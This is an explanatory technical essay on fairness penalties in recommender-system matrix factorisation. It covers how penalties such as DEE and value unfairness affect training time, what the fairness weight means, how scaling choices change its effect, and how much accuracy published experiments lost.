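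Other penalties avoid thresholds. Cho and colleagues suggest penalising the covariance between the raw prediction and the group labels, which has a slope everywhere. For two groups, however, zero covariance means only that their average predictions match. They also suggest penalising the mutual information between the raw prediction and the group labels. This is never smaller than the mutual information for the thresholded prediction, so if it is zero, both are zero, but it is harder to estimate.

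### Observed cells or the whole matrix

Yao and Huang's measures use only observed ratings, but a recommender mostly recommends items that the user has not rated. The penalty affects predictions for those items only indirectly, through the shared vectors. Yao and Huang warn that when ratings are especially sparse, fairness on the training ratings does not always carry over to held-out ones.

DEE covers every cell, including the blank ones that recommendations come from. On MovieLens 1M, about 96 per cent of cells have no rating, so only the shared vectors and the L2 term limit how far the penalty can move their predictions. Much of the improvement in DEE may therefore come from cells whose accuracy nobody can check, and RMSE on hidden ratings would barely reflect the change.

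The number of cells also affects speed. Yao and Huang note that their penalties take about as much arithmetic as the accuracy loss, so training time should roughly double. In practice a run on their simulated course data took 13.46 seconds without a penalty and 43.71 seconds with value unfairness, which they put down to loops and other overhead in the code. Cho and colleagues timed their own versions of several penalties, in seconds per run:

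| Data | No penalty | DEE | Value unfairness | UGF | CVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated courses | 2.15 | 13.23 | 5.83 | 7.05 | 7.16 |
| MovieLens 1M | 6.72 | 86.82 | 201.08 | 60.14 | 47.89 |
| Last FM | 16.27 | 192.02 | 477.14 | 136.69 | 104.42 |

Training on MovieLens 1M takes about 13 times as long with DEE. Value unfairness uses far fewer cells but is the slowest on both real datasets, probably because it needs two separate averages for each of several thousand items. It is faster than DEE on the simulated data, which has only 400 items.

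A penalty adds relatively less training time when the underlying model is slow to train. The fairness methods that *FairSplit* compared took between 0.93 and 1.76 times as long as plain training on its classifiers. Plain matrix factorisation trains so quickly that the penalty accounts for most of the total time. An extra 80 seconds hardly matters for one run, but it adds up when trying many weights.

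### Why the fast method for large systems breaks

Many large recommenders have no star ratings, only a record of which items each user has clicked, bought or played. Implicit alternating least squares (iALS) is a matrix factorisation method for such data, and *On the Regularization Landscape for the Linear Recommendation Models* (2026) still uses it as a baseline. iALS fits the recorded interactions and also pulls every score in the matrix towards 0 with a small weight α, because a blank cell is weak evidence that the user isn't interested in the item.

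The objective is hard to minimise over user and item vectors together. As *Latent Geometry of Taste* (2026) explains, holding one side fixed makes it quadratic in the other, and a formula then gives the exact minimum. If each vector is a single number, the best value for user i is

pᵢ = Σ qⱼ / (Σ qⱼ² + α Σ′ qⱼ² + μ)

where Σ covers the items the user has interacted with and Σ′ covers all items. Suppose three items have the values 1, 0.5 and 2, the user has interacted with the ones valued 1 and 2, and α and μ are both 0.1. Then pᵢ = 3/(5 + 0.525 + 0.1) = 0.53. With vectors of d numbers, the division becomes a set of d equations in d unknowns. The method solves these for every user, then does the same for every item, and repeats.

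This is fast for two reasons. No user's formula contains another user's vector, so many processors can work on different users at the same time. The sum over all items is the same for every user, so the program computes it once, and the amount of computation depends on the number of recorded interactions instead of the number of cells. The Million Song Dataset, a set of listening records, has 33.6 million interactions and about 23.5 billion cells, 700 times as many.

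An item's average score over all users is the dot product of its vector and the average user vector, s, so Togashi and Abe's exposure penalty equals ½ Σⱼ (qⱼ · s)². Each item vector can still be solved for separately, because s stays fixed while the item vectors change. This no longer works for the user vectors, because s depends on all of them. If one user's scores for popular items go up, the penalty pushes other users' scores for those items down. With vectors of 512 numbers, half a million small problems, one for each user, become a single problem with about 290 million unknowns.

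Group penalties link users in the same way. Gradient descent still works, because it computes every update from the current vectors and then applies them all together. But it converges slowly when there are many items, which is why large systems use iALS.

### Togashi and Abe's remedy

Togashi and Abe keep most of the alternating scheme by using ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, which splits a linked problem into parts and gradually forces the parts to agree. They treat s as a separate variable that must equal the average user vector p̄. With a penalty coefficient c, the objective becomes

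iALS loss + (c/2) Σⱼ (qⱼ · s)² + (ρ/2) ‖p̄ − s + w‖² − (ρ/2) ‖w‖²

The fairness penalty no longer contains any user's vector. The ρ term penalises disagreement between s and p̄, and w is a running total of past disagreement. Each round has four steps:

1. Solve for each item's vector separately, as in iALS, with one extra term for the penalty.
2. Update the user vectors. The ρ term still links all users through p̄, so Togashi and Abe linearise the rest of the objective, which means replacing it with its slope at the current vectors. Each user then takes an ordinary gradient step of size γ, independently of the others. Afterwards the program adds the same small correction to every user's vector, which moves the average part of the way towards s − w.
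3. Solve a small set of d equations for s, balancing a lower penalty against agreement with p̄.
4. Add the remaining disagreement, p̄ − s, to w.

If each vector is a single number, with p̄ = 0.5, w = 0, c = 1, ρ = 4 and item values whose squares add up to 4, step 3 gives s = (4 × 0.5)/(4 + 4) = 0.25, and step 4 raises w to 0.25. In the next round, the correction pulls the average user towards s − w = 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, which is further from 0.5 than s is. w keeps growing as long as the average stays above s.

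ADMM with three linked groups of variables does not converge in general, so Togashi and Abe prove a theorem for their own version. They assume that the vectors stay within fixed bounds, with C_V bounding the total squared size of the item vectors and C_s that of s. The changes from round to round then shrink to zero if γ is small enough and ρ is at least as large as both of these:

- 24 c² C_V C_s / μ_min, where μ_min is the smallest L2 weight on any item
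- ½ + √(¼ + 6 c² C_V²)

Doubling c quadruples the first bound and roughly doubles the second. The fairness weight therefore also restricts the optimiser's settings, and someone who raises c without changing ρ may be comparing a model that has converged with one that has not. The theorem guarantees only convergence to a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be the best model.

Togashi and Abe's settings don't meet the theorem's conditions. On MovieLens 20M, their random starting vectors for the 20,108 items have a total squared size of about 201, so C_V can't be smaller than that. At the smallest c in their search, 1,000, the second bound on ρ is about 490,000, but the largest ρ they tried in that search was 20,000. They also used a γ of 0.05, although the limit is below 0.00004. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the changes between rounds did become small in their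 runs. However, with c at 1,000, s and w became unstable when ρ was 363 or 5,000.

### Results at scale

Togashi and Abe compared their method with plain iALS on MovieLens 20M and the Million Song Dataset. They trained on 80 per cent of the users and tested the rankings on other users. At strict levels of fairness, their method ranked items better than plain iALS with its settings tuned for equal exposure. On MovieLens 20M it did worse than iALS when little fairness was required. With a large c, more items appeared in people's lists and the most-shown items got less exposure. NDCG fell from 0.426 to 0.378 on MovieLens 20M, but only from 0.297 to 0.283 on the song data. Togashi and Abe suggest that the drop was larger on MovieLens 20M because popularity is more unequal among the films, with a Gini index of 0.901 against 0.558 for the songs.

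In theory, each round takes less computation than a round of iALS because the user step solves no equations, and each round was also faster in the reported timings on MovieLens 20M. But the method needed many more rounds to reach acceptable quality, so it took longer overall.

Togashi, Abe and Saito (2024), in *Scalable and Provably Fair Exposure Control for Large-Scale Recommender Systems*, tested the same scheme under the name exADMM, adding a small set of product ratings from the review site Epinions and more rival methods. Training times, in seconds, were:

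| Method | Epinions | MovieLens 20M | Million Song |
|---|---|---|---|
| iALS, no penalty | 0.7 | 67.2 | 857.6 |
| exADMM | 1.7 | 98.0 | 1,533.1 |
| Mult-VAE, a neural network, no penalty | 72.6 | 1,872.6 | 22,580.1 |
| Multi-FR, a fairness-aware method | 4,011.3 | infeasible | infeasible |

Both iALS and exADMM ran for 50 rounds, so exADMM was slower per round, contrary to the theory and the earlier timings. Even so, training with the penalty took only 1.5 to 2.4 times as long as plain training, far less than DEE's thirteenfold increase on a much smaller dataset. exADMM balanced accuracy and fairness about as well as Multi-FR on Epinions. FairRec, which rearranges the lists after training, tended to do better when the fairness requirement was strong, and exADMM when accuracy mattered more. FairRec could not handle the song data.

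Togashi and colleagues also rescaled c and ρ by the square of the number of users, so that the settings would not depend on dataset size. Exposure became steadily more equal as the rescaled c rose. But the value they used to illustrate a large penalty still varied 30,000-fold across datasets, from 0.09 on Epinions to 0.001 on the song data and 0.000003 on MovieLens 20M.

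## What does the weight between 0 and 1 mean?

Nobody can tell how fair a model will be from its fairness weight without knowing what the weight multiplies. The weight's effect depends on the units of the accuracy loss and the penalty, even when it is restricted to the range from 0 to 1 and looks like a percentage.

### From λ to the penalty coefficient

Cho and colleagues minimise

(1 − λ) Σ (rᵢⱼ − yᵢⱼ)² + λ × fairness penalty

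where the sum covers the observed ratings. Dividing an objective by a positive number doesn't change which model minimises it, so dividing by 1 − λ gives an equivalent version:

Σ (rᵢⱼ − yᵢⱼ)² + c × fairness penalty, with c = λ/(1 − λ)

Since λ = c/(1 + c), values of 1, 9 and 99 for c correspond to 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 for λ. Yao and Huang add the penalty to the loss without a weight, so their c is 1 and their λ is 0.5.

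The same increase in λ changes c more as λ approaches 1. Raising λ from 0.50 to 0.51 increases c by 4 per cent, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles c, from 49 to 99. Testing λ at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 covers only values of c between 0.11 and 9.

### Two groups and one item

Suppose two groups of equal size rate an item, and their true average ratings are 4 and 2. A model predicts 3 + d for the first group and 3 − d for the second. It matches both averages when d = 1 and gives both groups the same prediction when d = 0. Each prediction misses its group's average by 1 − d, so the average accuracy loss is (1 − d)² plus a constant for the variation within each group.

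The gap between the two predictions is 2d. With the squared gap as the penalty, the objective is

(1 − λ)(1 − d)² + λ(2d)²

Its slope is −2(1 − λ)(1 − d) + 8λd, which is zero at

d = (1 − λ)/(1 + 3λ)

With the absolute gap as the penalty, it is easier to use c. The objective is (1 − d)² + 2cd, and its minimum is at d = 1 − c, or at 0 once c reaches 1. The two penalties respond very differently to the same weight:

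| λ | c | Gap left, squared penalty | Gap left, absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.005 | 0 |

A λ of 0.2 halves the gap under the squared penalty but removes only a quarter of it under the absolute penalty. At 0.5, the squared penalty removes 80 per cent of the gap and the absolute penalty removes all of it. The squared penalty weakens as the gap closes, so it never reaches parity while λ is below 1. With the absolute penalty, any λ above 0.5 gives the same model as 0.5.

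The effect also depends on how large the groups are. If one group supplies a share s of the ratings, the smallest accuracy loss for a given gap g is s(1 − s)(2 − g)², and the squared penalty leaves a gap of

g = 2s(1 − s)/(s(1 − s) + c)

With groups of equal size and λ = 0.2, the gap is again 1. If one group supplies 10 per cent of the ratings, the gap falls to 0.53, so the same weight removes 74 per cent of it instead of half. A small group counts for little in the average error, so changing its predictions raises that error less than changing the large group's by the same amount. The small group's predictions therefore move by 1.32 stars and the large group's by 0.15.

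### The weight as a price

Each possible model can be plotted as a point, with its penalty on the horizontal axis and its accuracy loss on the vertical axis. Stanford lecture notes on least squares with several objectives explain that all points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line with slope −c. *Regularized Least Squares*, also course notes, gives each objective its own weight and shows that the slope is minus the ratio of the two weights. With weights of λ and 1 − λ, the slope is −λ/(1 − λ), which again equals −c.

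Minimising the total means moving this line down and to the left until it only just touches the region of achievable models. It touches the trade-off curve at the chosen model, and if the curve is smooth there, the two have the same slope. Reducing the penalty by a further small amount therefore raises the accuracy loss by c times that amount, so c is measured in units of accuracy loss per unit of penalty. Where the curve bulges up and to the right, the line skips some trade-offs, and no weight selects them.

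In the two-group case, for example, the squared penalty with λ = 0.2 gives a penalty of 1 and an accuracy loss of 0.25. Reducing the penalty by 0.04, to 0.96, raises the accuracy loss by about 0.01, to about 0.26. The ratio of the increase to the reduction is about 0.25, which is c.

With the absolute penalty, removing the last of the parity gap increases the prediction loss by 1 per unit of gap removed, so a coefficient of c = 1 is enough to close the gap. At λ = 0.99 the coefficient is 99, but the model is the same as at c = 1 because there is no gap left to remove. A large weight in a published paper may therefore suggest a much greater loss of accuracy than actually occurred.

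Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, relate the coefficient to the problem of finding the lowest loss that keeps a measure within a stated limit. If the loss and the measure are both convex (bowl-shaped), the right coefficient is the limit's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable loss falls as the limit relaxes. In the two-group case, a limit of 1 on the squared gap has a multiplier of 0.25. But finding this number required knowing the formula for the curve, and Ramirez and colleagues point out that people rarely know the correct coefficients in advance. They add that a coefficient has no meaning on its own, since it only weights one quantity against others that may have different units.

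### What a higher weight guarantees

At a global minimum, meaning the lowest point of the whole objective, raising λ can't make the penalty larger or the accuracy loss smaller. Let A₁ and F₁ be the accuracy loss and the penalty of the best model for a coefficient c₁, and let A₂ and F₂ be those of the best model for a larger coefficient c₂. Each model is at least as good as the other under its own coefficient:

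A₁ + c₁F₁ ≤ A₂ + c₁F₂

A₂ + c₂F₂ ≤ A₁ + c₂F₁

Adding the two lines and cancelling A₁ and A₂ leaves (c₂ − c₁)(F₂ − F₁) ≤ 0. Since c₂ is larger than c₁, F₂ can't be larger than F₁. The first line then gives A₂ − A₁ ≥ c₁(F₁ − F₂) ≥ 0, so the accuracy loss A₂ can't be smaller than A₁. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) uses the same argument for the penalty in an unrelated statistical problem. The proof doesn't require the objective to be convex, and the result holds even if several models tie for the lowest total. *Trade-off Invariance Principle for minimizers of regularized functionals* (2024) proves that every best model at the higher weight has a penalty no larger than that of any best model at the lower weight.

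The two lines also imply that, between the two models, the average increase in accuracy loss per unit reduction in the penalty lies between c₁ and c₂. In the two-group case with the squared penalty, raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the accuracy loss from 0.25 to 0.64 and reduces the penalty from 1 to 0.16. The average increase is 0.39/0.84 = 0.46 per unit, which lies between c₁ = 0.25 and c₂ = 1.

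If the objective also contains an L2 term, A is the sum of the accuracy loss and the L2 term. The guarantee then applies only to this sum, so the accuracy loss alone could improve slightly while the L2 term gets worse.

If the run with the larger weight settles in a poor local minimum, the second inequality may be false, and then the penalty can rise with λ. The proof therefore gives a check on the training runs. If a higher weight produces a larger training penalty, then for at least one of the two weights, the model trained with the other weight has a lower total, so at least one run did not reach the global minimum.

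Random variation can also hide the effect of a small change in λ. In one of Cho and colleagues' simulations, the DEE of the plain model averaged 0.120 over five trials, with a standard deviation of 0.041, about a third of the mean.

*When Popularity Fails* (2026) reports a case in which raising the weight reduced both accuracy and fairness. It uses adversarial training, which usually sets the recommender against a second model trained to predict group membership. Raising the weight from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered the score for fair exposure from 0.612 to 0.573. Raising it again to 0.1 lowered the share of users with a relevant item among their top ten from 0.0755 to 0.0698, and the score for equal treatment of groups dropped to 0.530. The paper attributes this to unstable training. Adversarial training looks for a balance between two opposed models instead of the minimum of one objective, so the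 proof does not apply to it.

The guarantee also covers only the values in the training objective. When Yao and Huang added a value unfairness penalty on their simulated courses, the error on unseen ratings fell from 0.317 to 0.130. This is consistent with the proof, because the accuracy loss on the training ratings could still have risen. A penalty that stops the model from fitting chance patterns in a biased sample may well improve its predictions on unseen ratings.

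### Changing the rating scale

If a website moves from a five-star scale to a ten-point scale by doubling every rating, the same λ may produce a different model, even though nobody's tastes have changed. In the two-group case, the true averages become 8 and 4, and the accuracy loss is (2 − d)² for predictions of 6 + d and 6 − d. With the absolute penalty, d is now 2 − c, so the model reaches parity at c = 2, which means λ = 2/3 instead of 1/2. At λ = 1/2, half of the gap remains.

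The squared penalty doesn't have this problem, because doubling the ratings quadruples both the squared error and the squared gap. The problem is worse for a penalty based on shares of positive predictions. If the threshold doubles along with the ratings, DEE stays the same while the squared error quadruples, so c has to quadruple too. A model trained with λ = 0.9 on the old scale would need about 0.973 on the new one.

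Smoothing mixes these cases. Yao and Huang square only gaps smaller than 1, so doubling the ratings can push a gap to 1 or more, where it is no longer squared.

The L2 weight μ needs adjusting too. Doubling the product of two vectors means making each only √2 times as long, so their squared lengths double while squared errors quadruple, and μ has to double to have the same effect. *On the Regularization Landscape for the Linear Recommendation Models* points out that a penalty on the square of a matrix's nuclear norm, a standard measure of its overall size, would not need rescaling, and argues that this makes it easier to search for a good setting.

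### Summing or averaging the accuracy loss

The two-group calculation averaged the squared errors. Summing them over N ratings instead makes the accuracy loss N times as large, so the squared penalty gives d = 1/(1 + 4c/N). At λ = 0.5 and 1,000 ratings, the gap shrinks by 0.4 per cent instead of 80 per cent.

The difference is enormous on real data. Cho and colleagues trained on 90 per cent of MovieLens 1M, which is about 900,000 ratings. Their plain factorisation had an RMSE of 0.854 on the other ratings, so its average squared error was about 0.73, and its DEE was about 0.24. With λ = 0.9, the two terms of the objective would be roughly:

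| Accuracy loss | Weighted accuracy loss | Weighted DEE |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Summed | 66,000 | 0.22 |

For the summed version to match the averaged one, c would have to be 900,000 times as large, or about 8.1 million. λ would then be within about 0.00000012 of 1, a difference that the single-precision numbers common in machine learning can barely represent.

Cho and colleagues' formula sums the squared errors, but their results fit an average much better. In their simulation with the widest preference gap, they used a λ of 0.99, and the penalty cut DEE from 0.586 to 0.012 while the RMSE rose from 0.08 to 0.68, so the squared error rose by about 0.46 per rating. If the error on the training ratings rose by a similar amount, the weighted accuracy loss went up by 0.0046 with averaging. The weighted penalty, smoothed as they describe, went down by about 0.0056, so the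 total fell, as it should. With a sum over some 43,000 training ratings, the weighted accuracy loss would have gone up by about 198 for the same 0.0056 drop in the penalty, and the model without the penalty would have had a far lower total.

With averaging, the same calculation for MovieLens 1M gives a cost of 0.0017 and a gain of 0.0020. Their program therefore very probably averaged the loss or rescaled one of the terms. Someone who used the printed formula with λ = 0.9 would probably see almost no effect from the penalty, and might wrongly conclude that DEE is hard to reduce.

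A summed loss also makes the effect of the weight depend on how much data there is. If a company retrains its recommender with the same λ as ratings accumulate, the accuracy loss grows with the number of ratings while the penalty doesn't. When the number of ratings doubles, fairness has half its former weight relative to accuracy.

### Effects on the L2 term and the step size

Raising λ can also strengthen the L2 term. In the training step described earlier, the L2 term stands outside the weighting, so the objective is

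(1 − λ) × accuracy loss + λ × fairness penalty + μ × L2 term

Dividing the objective by 1 − λ changes the L2 coefficient from μ to μ/(1 − λ). Relative to accuracy, the L2 term is therefore ten times as strong at λ = 0.9 as at λ = 0, and a hundred times as strong at λ = 0.99.

For example, a user's vector might be a single number p, and the user might have rated items with values of 1 and 2 at 1 and 2 points above the offsets. If the loss is a sum and the penalty doesn't affect this user, the best value is p = 5/(5 + μ/(1 − λ)). With μ = 0.5, p is 0.91 at λ = 0, 0.5 at λ = 0.9 and 0.09 at λ = 0.99. Raising λ to 0.99 therefore removes most of this user's estimated taste from the predictions, even though the fairness penalty doesn't affect them.

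As all the vectors shrink, the predictions fall back towards the offsets, and differences between women's and men's predictions for particular items disappear, which can look like success. If an experiment raises λ and keeps μ fixed, we therefore can't tell how much of the improvement in fairness came from the penalty. Multiplying the L2 term by 1 − λ as well solves the problem. So does the coefficient form used by Yao and Huang and by Togashi and colleagues, which leaves the accuracy loss and the L2 term unchanged. Cho and colleagues' objective has no explicit L2 term.

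The two forms have the same minimum but can behave differently during training. Gradient descent overshoots and diverges if the step size γ is too large for the curvature of the objective. For the two-group case with the squared penalty, the coefficient form is stable only if γ is below 1/(1 + 4c). That limit is 0.2 at c = 1, 0.027 at c = 9 and 0.0025 at c = 99, so a step size that works for a small weight can fail for a large one. The normalised form is stable for every λ if γ is below 0.25.

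However, the normalised form also multiplies the accuracy slope by 1 − λ. Where the penalty has no slope, such as for predictions far from DEE's threshold, a λ of 0.99 makes learning a hundred times slower, and a run of fixed length may stop long before the model fits the ratings. Adam largely avoids both problems because it divides each step by the recent size of the slopes, which cancels any factor that multiplies the whole objective. It doesn't cancel the change in the L2 term, because that change alters the balance between terms.

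### A case where most of the scale does nothing

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment*, measured how the balance between accuracy and fairness shifts over a wide range of weights. They froze a matrix factorisation and trained a small neural network, called an adapter, that adds a correction to each score. The corrections were meant to spread exposure more evenly across item providers, such as the brands of beauty products sold on Amazon.

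Their accuracy loss is 1 minus a smoothed NDCG, averaged over users. Their fairness penalty is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the actual shares of exposure are from a target and is 0 when they match. They put the weight on the accuracy loss instead of the penalty, so c is 1 divided by their weight. Converted to λ, their results on the beauty products were:

| Weight on accuracy | c | λ | Result |
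|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0001 | Above 10,000 | Above 0.9999 | Most equal exposure, moderate loss of accuracy |
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10,000 to 1,000 | 0.9999 to 0.999 | Gradual trade-off, the range they recommend |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 100 to 10 | 0.99 to 0.91 | The adapter changes almost nothing |

Fairness would show almost no change across λ values from 0.91 to 0.99, and smaller values would presumably do no better. The useful range takes up about a thousandth of the scale. Li, Cheng and colleagues say this is because the slopes of the accuracy loss are inherently larger than those of the fairness penalty.

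The sizes of the two terms don't predict this, because gradient descent responds to slopes, and two quantities of equal size can have very different slopes. The frozen recommender had an NDCG of 0.10, so the accuracy loss started near 0.9. The provider exposure figures that Li, Cheng and colleagues report imply a divergence from equal exposure of about 1.1. Judged by size alone, the two terms would seem to need a λ of about 0.5.

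Interpreting the weight as a trade-off rate between accuracy and fairness fails badly here. In the main result for beauty products, NDCG fell by 0.0057 and the divergence from equal exposure fell by about 0.19, so each unit of divergence removed lowered NDCG by roughly 0.03. At c = 100, a global minimum would include any reduction in divergence that lowered accuracy by less than 100 per unit, yet the adapter barely changed the scores. Either training stopped far from the global minimum, or the smoothed quantities it minimised differ greatly from the reported ones. Both are possible, since the method replaces the sorting of items with a smooth approximation.

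Li, Cheng and colleagues use a penalty that also has two weights of its own, one for inequality between groups of providers and one for inequality within them. When the two weights were equal, raising the within-group weight to five times the between-group weight made exposure more equal inside every group, as intended. But when they removed the between-group part, exposure became less equal among the moderately exposed and least-exposed providers. A likely reason is that the formula multiplies each group's inequality by the group's share of exposure. With nothing to raise the shares of the less-exposed groups, inequality inside them hardly affected the penalty.

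## How much accuracy is lost when the penalty is applied?

In published experiments, the penalty's effect ranges from cutting the error by more than half to increasing it tenfold. Much of this variation depends on why the groups' predictions differ. A penalty that corrects for missing ratings can reduce accuracy only slightly or even improve it, but one that overrides a real difference in taste makes the predictions much worse.

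### A penalty that improved the predictions

In 2017 Yao and Huang tested their penalties on simulated course ratings that had both observation bias and population imbalance. They gave the accuracy loss and the penalty equal weight and repeated the test on three generated datasets. They then compared the predictions for cells outside the training data with the true expected ratings. In the table each row is a penalty, each column is a measure, and lower is better throughout:

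| Penalty | Squared error | Value | Absolute | Underestimation | Overestimation | Non-parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.649 | 0.443 | 0.107 | 0.544 | 0.362 |
| Value | 0.130 | 0.245 | 0.177 | 0.063 | 0.199 | 0.324 |
| Absolute | 0.205 | 0.535 | 0.267 | 0.135 | 0.400 | 0.294 |
| Underestimation | 0.269 | 0.512 | 0.401 | 0.060 | 0.456 | 0.357 |
| Overestimation | 0.130 | 0.296 | 0.172 | 0.074 | 0.228 | 0.321 |
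| Non-parity | 0.324 | 0.697 | 0.453 | 0.124 | 0.573 | 0.251 |

The value penalty cut the error from 0.317 to 0.130, and the overestimation penalty reduced it by the same amount. Only the non-parity penalty raised the error, and the increase was smaller than the random variation between runs.

Plain factorisation left a lot of room for improvement. Every expected rating in the simulation is +0.6 or −0.6, so predicting 0 for every student and course would give a squared error of 0.36. The plain model's error was 0.317, only slightly lower.

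The penalties also use each student's gender, which the plain model does not. In this simulation, gender determines whether a student tends to like the courses that appeal to most women or those that appeal to most men, and it predicts the student's taste for STEM four times out of five. Predicting the true average for a student's gender on each course would give an error of about 0.08 if the three types of course were equally common. Part of the improvement may therefore come from adding gender to the training, not from fairness as such. Yao and Huang did not include a plain model with gender as an input, which would have separated the two effects.

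The penalties were also tested on MovieLens 1M, using 1,006 films from five genres and the 2,953 users who had rated at least 50 of them. Over five random splits of the ratings, the error stayed between 0.885 and 0.888 whichever penalty was used. Accuracy hardly changed because the penalties hardly changed the models, and most of them did little for fairness either. The value penalty lowered value unfairness from 0.234 to 0.223, and the absolute penalty lowered absolute unfairness from 0.126 to 0.124.

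Non-parity was the exception, falling from 0.036 to 0.010 with no visible loss of accuracy, because the gap was already tiny. Moving two groups' average predictions 0.026 stars closer adds less than 0.0002 to the squared error.

### Missing ratings and real differences

Cho and colleagues reported similar costs for real data in 2022. They used vectors of 512 numbers, kept 10 per cent of the ratings for testing, and averaged five runs. Their DEE penalty raised the RMSE by 1.2 per cent on MovieLens 1M and by 2.6 per cent on Last FM, and it removed at least 90 per cent of the gap on both. They also trained on simulated ratings, varying either how many ratings were missing or how much the groups' tastes differed:

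| Data | RMSE, plain | RMSE, with penalty | DEE, plain | DEE, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 0.8541 | 0.8641 | 0.2447 | 0.0014 |
| Last FM | 0.6720 | 0.6892 | 0.0840 | 0.0082 |
| Missing ratings, severe | 0.8889 | 0.9020 | 0.1201 | 0.0025 |
| Missing ratings, moderate | 0.8423 | 0.8611 | 0.1002 | 0.0022 |
| Missing ratings, milder | 0.8031 | 0.8240 | 0.0783 | 0.0045 |
| Preference gap, 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.0582 | 0.4525 | 0.1952 | 0.0049 |
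| Preference gap, 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.0600 | 0.6125 | 0.3789 | 0.0115 |
| Preference gap, 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.0837 | 0.6821 | 0.5859 | 0.0123 |

In the last three rows, the first number is the probability that a student likes a course of their own group's kind, and the second is the probability that they like a course of the other group's kind. The abstract calls the loss of accuracy a "minor degradation". That description fits the first five rows but not the last three, which appear in the appendix. The only simulation in the main results table is the severe case of missing ratings.

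When the groups' preferences really differ, accurate predictions are unequal, so making them equal always loses some accuracy. Ratings in the simulation are +1 or −1, and a prediction counts as positive if it is at least 0. At the widest preference gap, a perfect model gives students positive predictions for 40 per cent of their own group's courses and 10 per cent of the other group's. To make both shares 25 per cent, the model must change 15 per cent of its predictions from positive to negative or the reverse. The smallest such change moves a prediction from +1 or −1 to the threshold, which is an error of 1. The average squared error is therefore at least 0.15, and the RMSE is at least 0.39.

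The penalised model had an RMSE of 0.68, so its squared error was about three times the minimum for a fair model. For the narrower gaps, it was about four times the minimum. A model that predicted −0.5 for everything would have learned nothing about any user, but it would also have a DEE of 0, with an RMSE of 0.87. The trained model's squared error was roughly midway between that model's and the best fair model's.

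Some of this extra error probably comes from training and not from a conflict between accuracy and fairness. In the same three simulations, the value unfairness penalty raised the RMSE to about 0.34 each time. A perfect model has no value unfairness, so this penalty need not have raised the error at all. The weight may have been too high for the accuracy term to have much influence, or training may have stopped too early. The same problem could have affected the DEE penalty.

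Correcting for missing ratings reduces accuracy far less, but the DEE penalty did not improve accuracy in this case, whereas Yao and Huang's value penalty did. The two tests measure different things, because Cho and colleagues drew their test ratings from the same biased sample as their training ratings. In the severe case, students rated 20 per cent of their own group's courses and 1 per cent of the other group's, so about 95 per cent of the test ratings are for courses from the student's own group. If the penalty improved predictions for the other group's courses, the RMSE would barely change.

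The real datasets also contain preference gaps. Cho and colleagues estimated that men on Last FM like 55 per cent of the hip-hop artists they play and 42 per cent of the musical ones, while women like 44 and 53 per cent respectively. These gaps are about as wide as the narrowest simulated gap, but the squared error rose by only about 0.02 on Last FM, compared with 0.20 in the simulation.

A likely reason is that the predictions for Last FM are much less certain. In the simulation, almost every prediction is close to +1 or −1, so moving one across the threshold adds a large error. With a plain RMSE of 0.67, many of the Last FM predictions must be nearer the threshold, where a small change can move them across. RMSE also doesn't measure changes in blank cells, which make up more than 99 per cent of the Last FM matrix. A small rise in RMSE therefore doesn't prove that the groups' real tastes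 are nearly the same.

The choice of model can affect accuracy more than the penalty does. Cho and colleagues also trained an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct each user's row of ratings. On MovieLens 1M, the DEE penalty cut the autoencoder's DEE from 0.2477 to 0.0120 and raised its RMSE from 0.8369 to 0.8437, which is still better than plain matrix factorisation.

### Improving one measure can worsen another

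A penalty usually improves the measure it contains, but its effect on other measures varies. Cho and colleagues trained matrix factorisation on MovieLens 1M with several penalties. The "same-rating gap" in the table is their compromise measure, which works like DEE but compares only cells with the same kind of true rating, positive or negative.

| Penalty | RMSE | DEE | Same-rating gap | Value unfairness | UGF | CVS |
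|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.854 | 0.245 | 0.349 | 0.323 | 0.006 | 0.129 |
| DEE | 0.864 | 0.001 | 0.301 | 0.294 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Same-rating gap | 0.858 | 0.145 | 0.028 | 0.323 | 0.005 | 0.067 |
| Value unfairness | 0.853 | 0.366 | 0.468 | 0.094 | 0.026 | 0.139 |
| UGF | 0.855 | 0.249 | 0.366 | 0.329 | 0.000 | 0.136 |
| CVS | 0.855 | 0.072 | 0.326 | 0.332 | 0.007 | 0.000 |

The value unfairness penalty cut value unfairness by 71 per cent but raised DEE by half, from 0.2447 to 0.3659. The penalty pulls the average predicted ratings for women and men on each film towards the average ratings each group gave. If women and men rated some genres differently, predictions closer to those averages will reproduce that difference, which DEE measures as unfairness. CVS and UGF rose by only 0.01 and 0.02, so much of the increase in DEE probably comes from women and men getting high predictions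 for different genres.

This conflict doesn't always appear. The value penalty lowered DEE from 0.2477 to 0.2138 with the autoencoder, and lowered it slightly in the simulation with severe missing ratings. The DEE penalty lowered value unfairness on MovieLens but raised it from 0.230 to 0.278 on Last FM, and from 0.073 to 0.187 in the simulation with the widest preference gap, where equal shares require wrong predictions.

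The same-rating penalty reduced accuracy by about a third as much as the DEE penalty did. But it left 59 per cent of the original DEE, and the DEE penalty left 86 per cent of the original same-rating gap. Reporting only one of these measures could make either model look nearly fair or still quite unfair.

Penalising DER, which compares item groups within each user group, gave the best result on MovieLens. It cut DEE by 95 per cent, to 0.011, with no measurable loss of accuracy (RMSE 0.853). On Last FM it cut DEE only from 0.084 to 0.071, because DER does not measure the gap between women's and men's overall shares of positive predictions. When the two user groups are equal in size, that gap adds twice its size to DEE. On Last FM the gap was 0.0356 after training with the DER penalty, which accounts for all the remaining DEE. MovieLens had almost no such gap before training.

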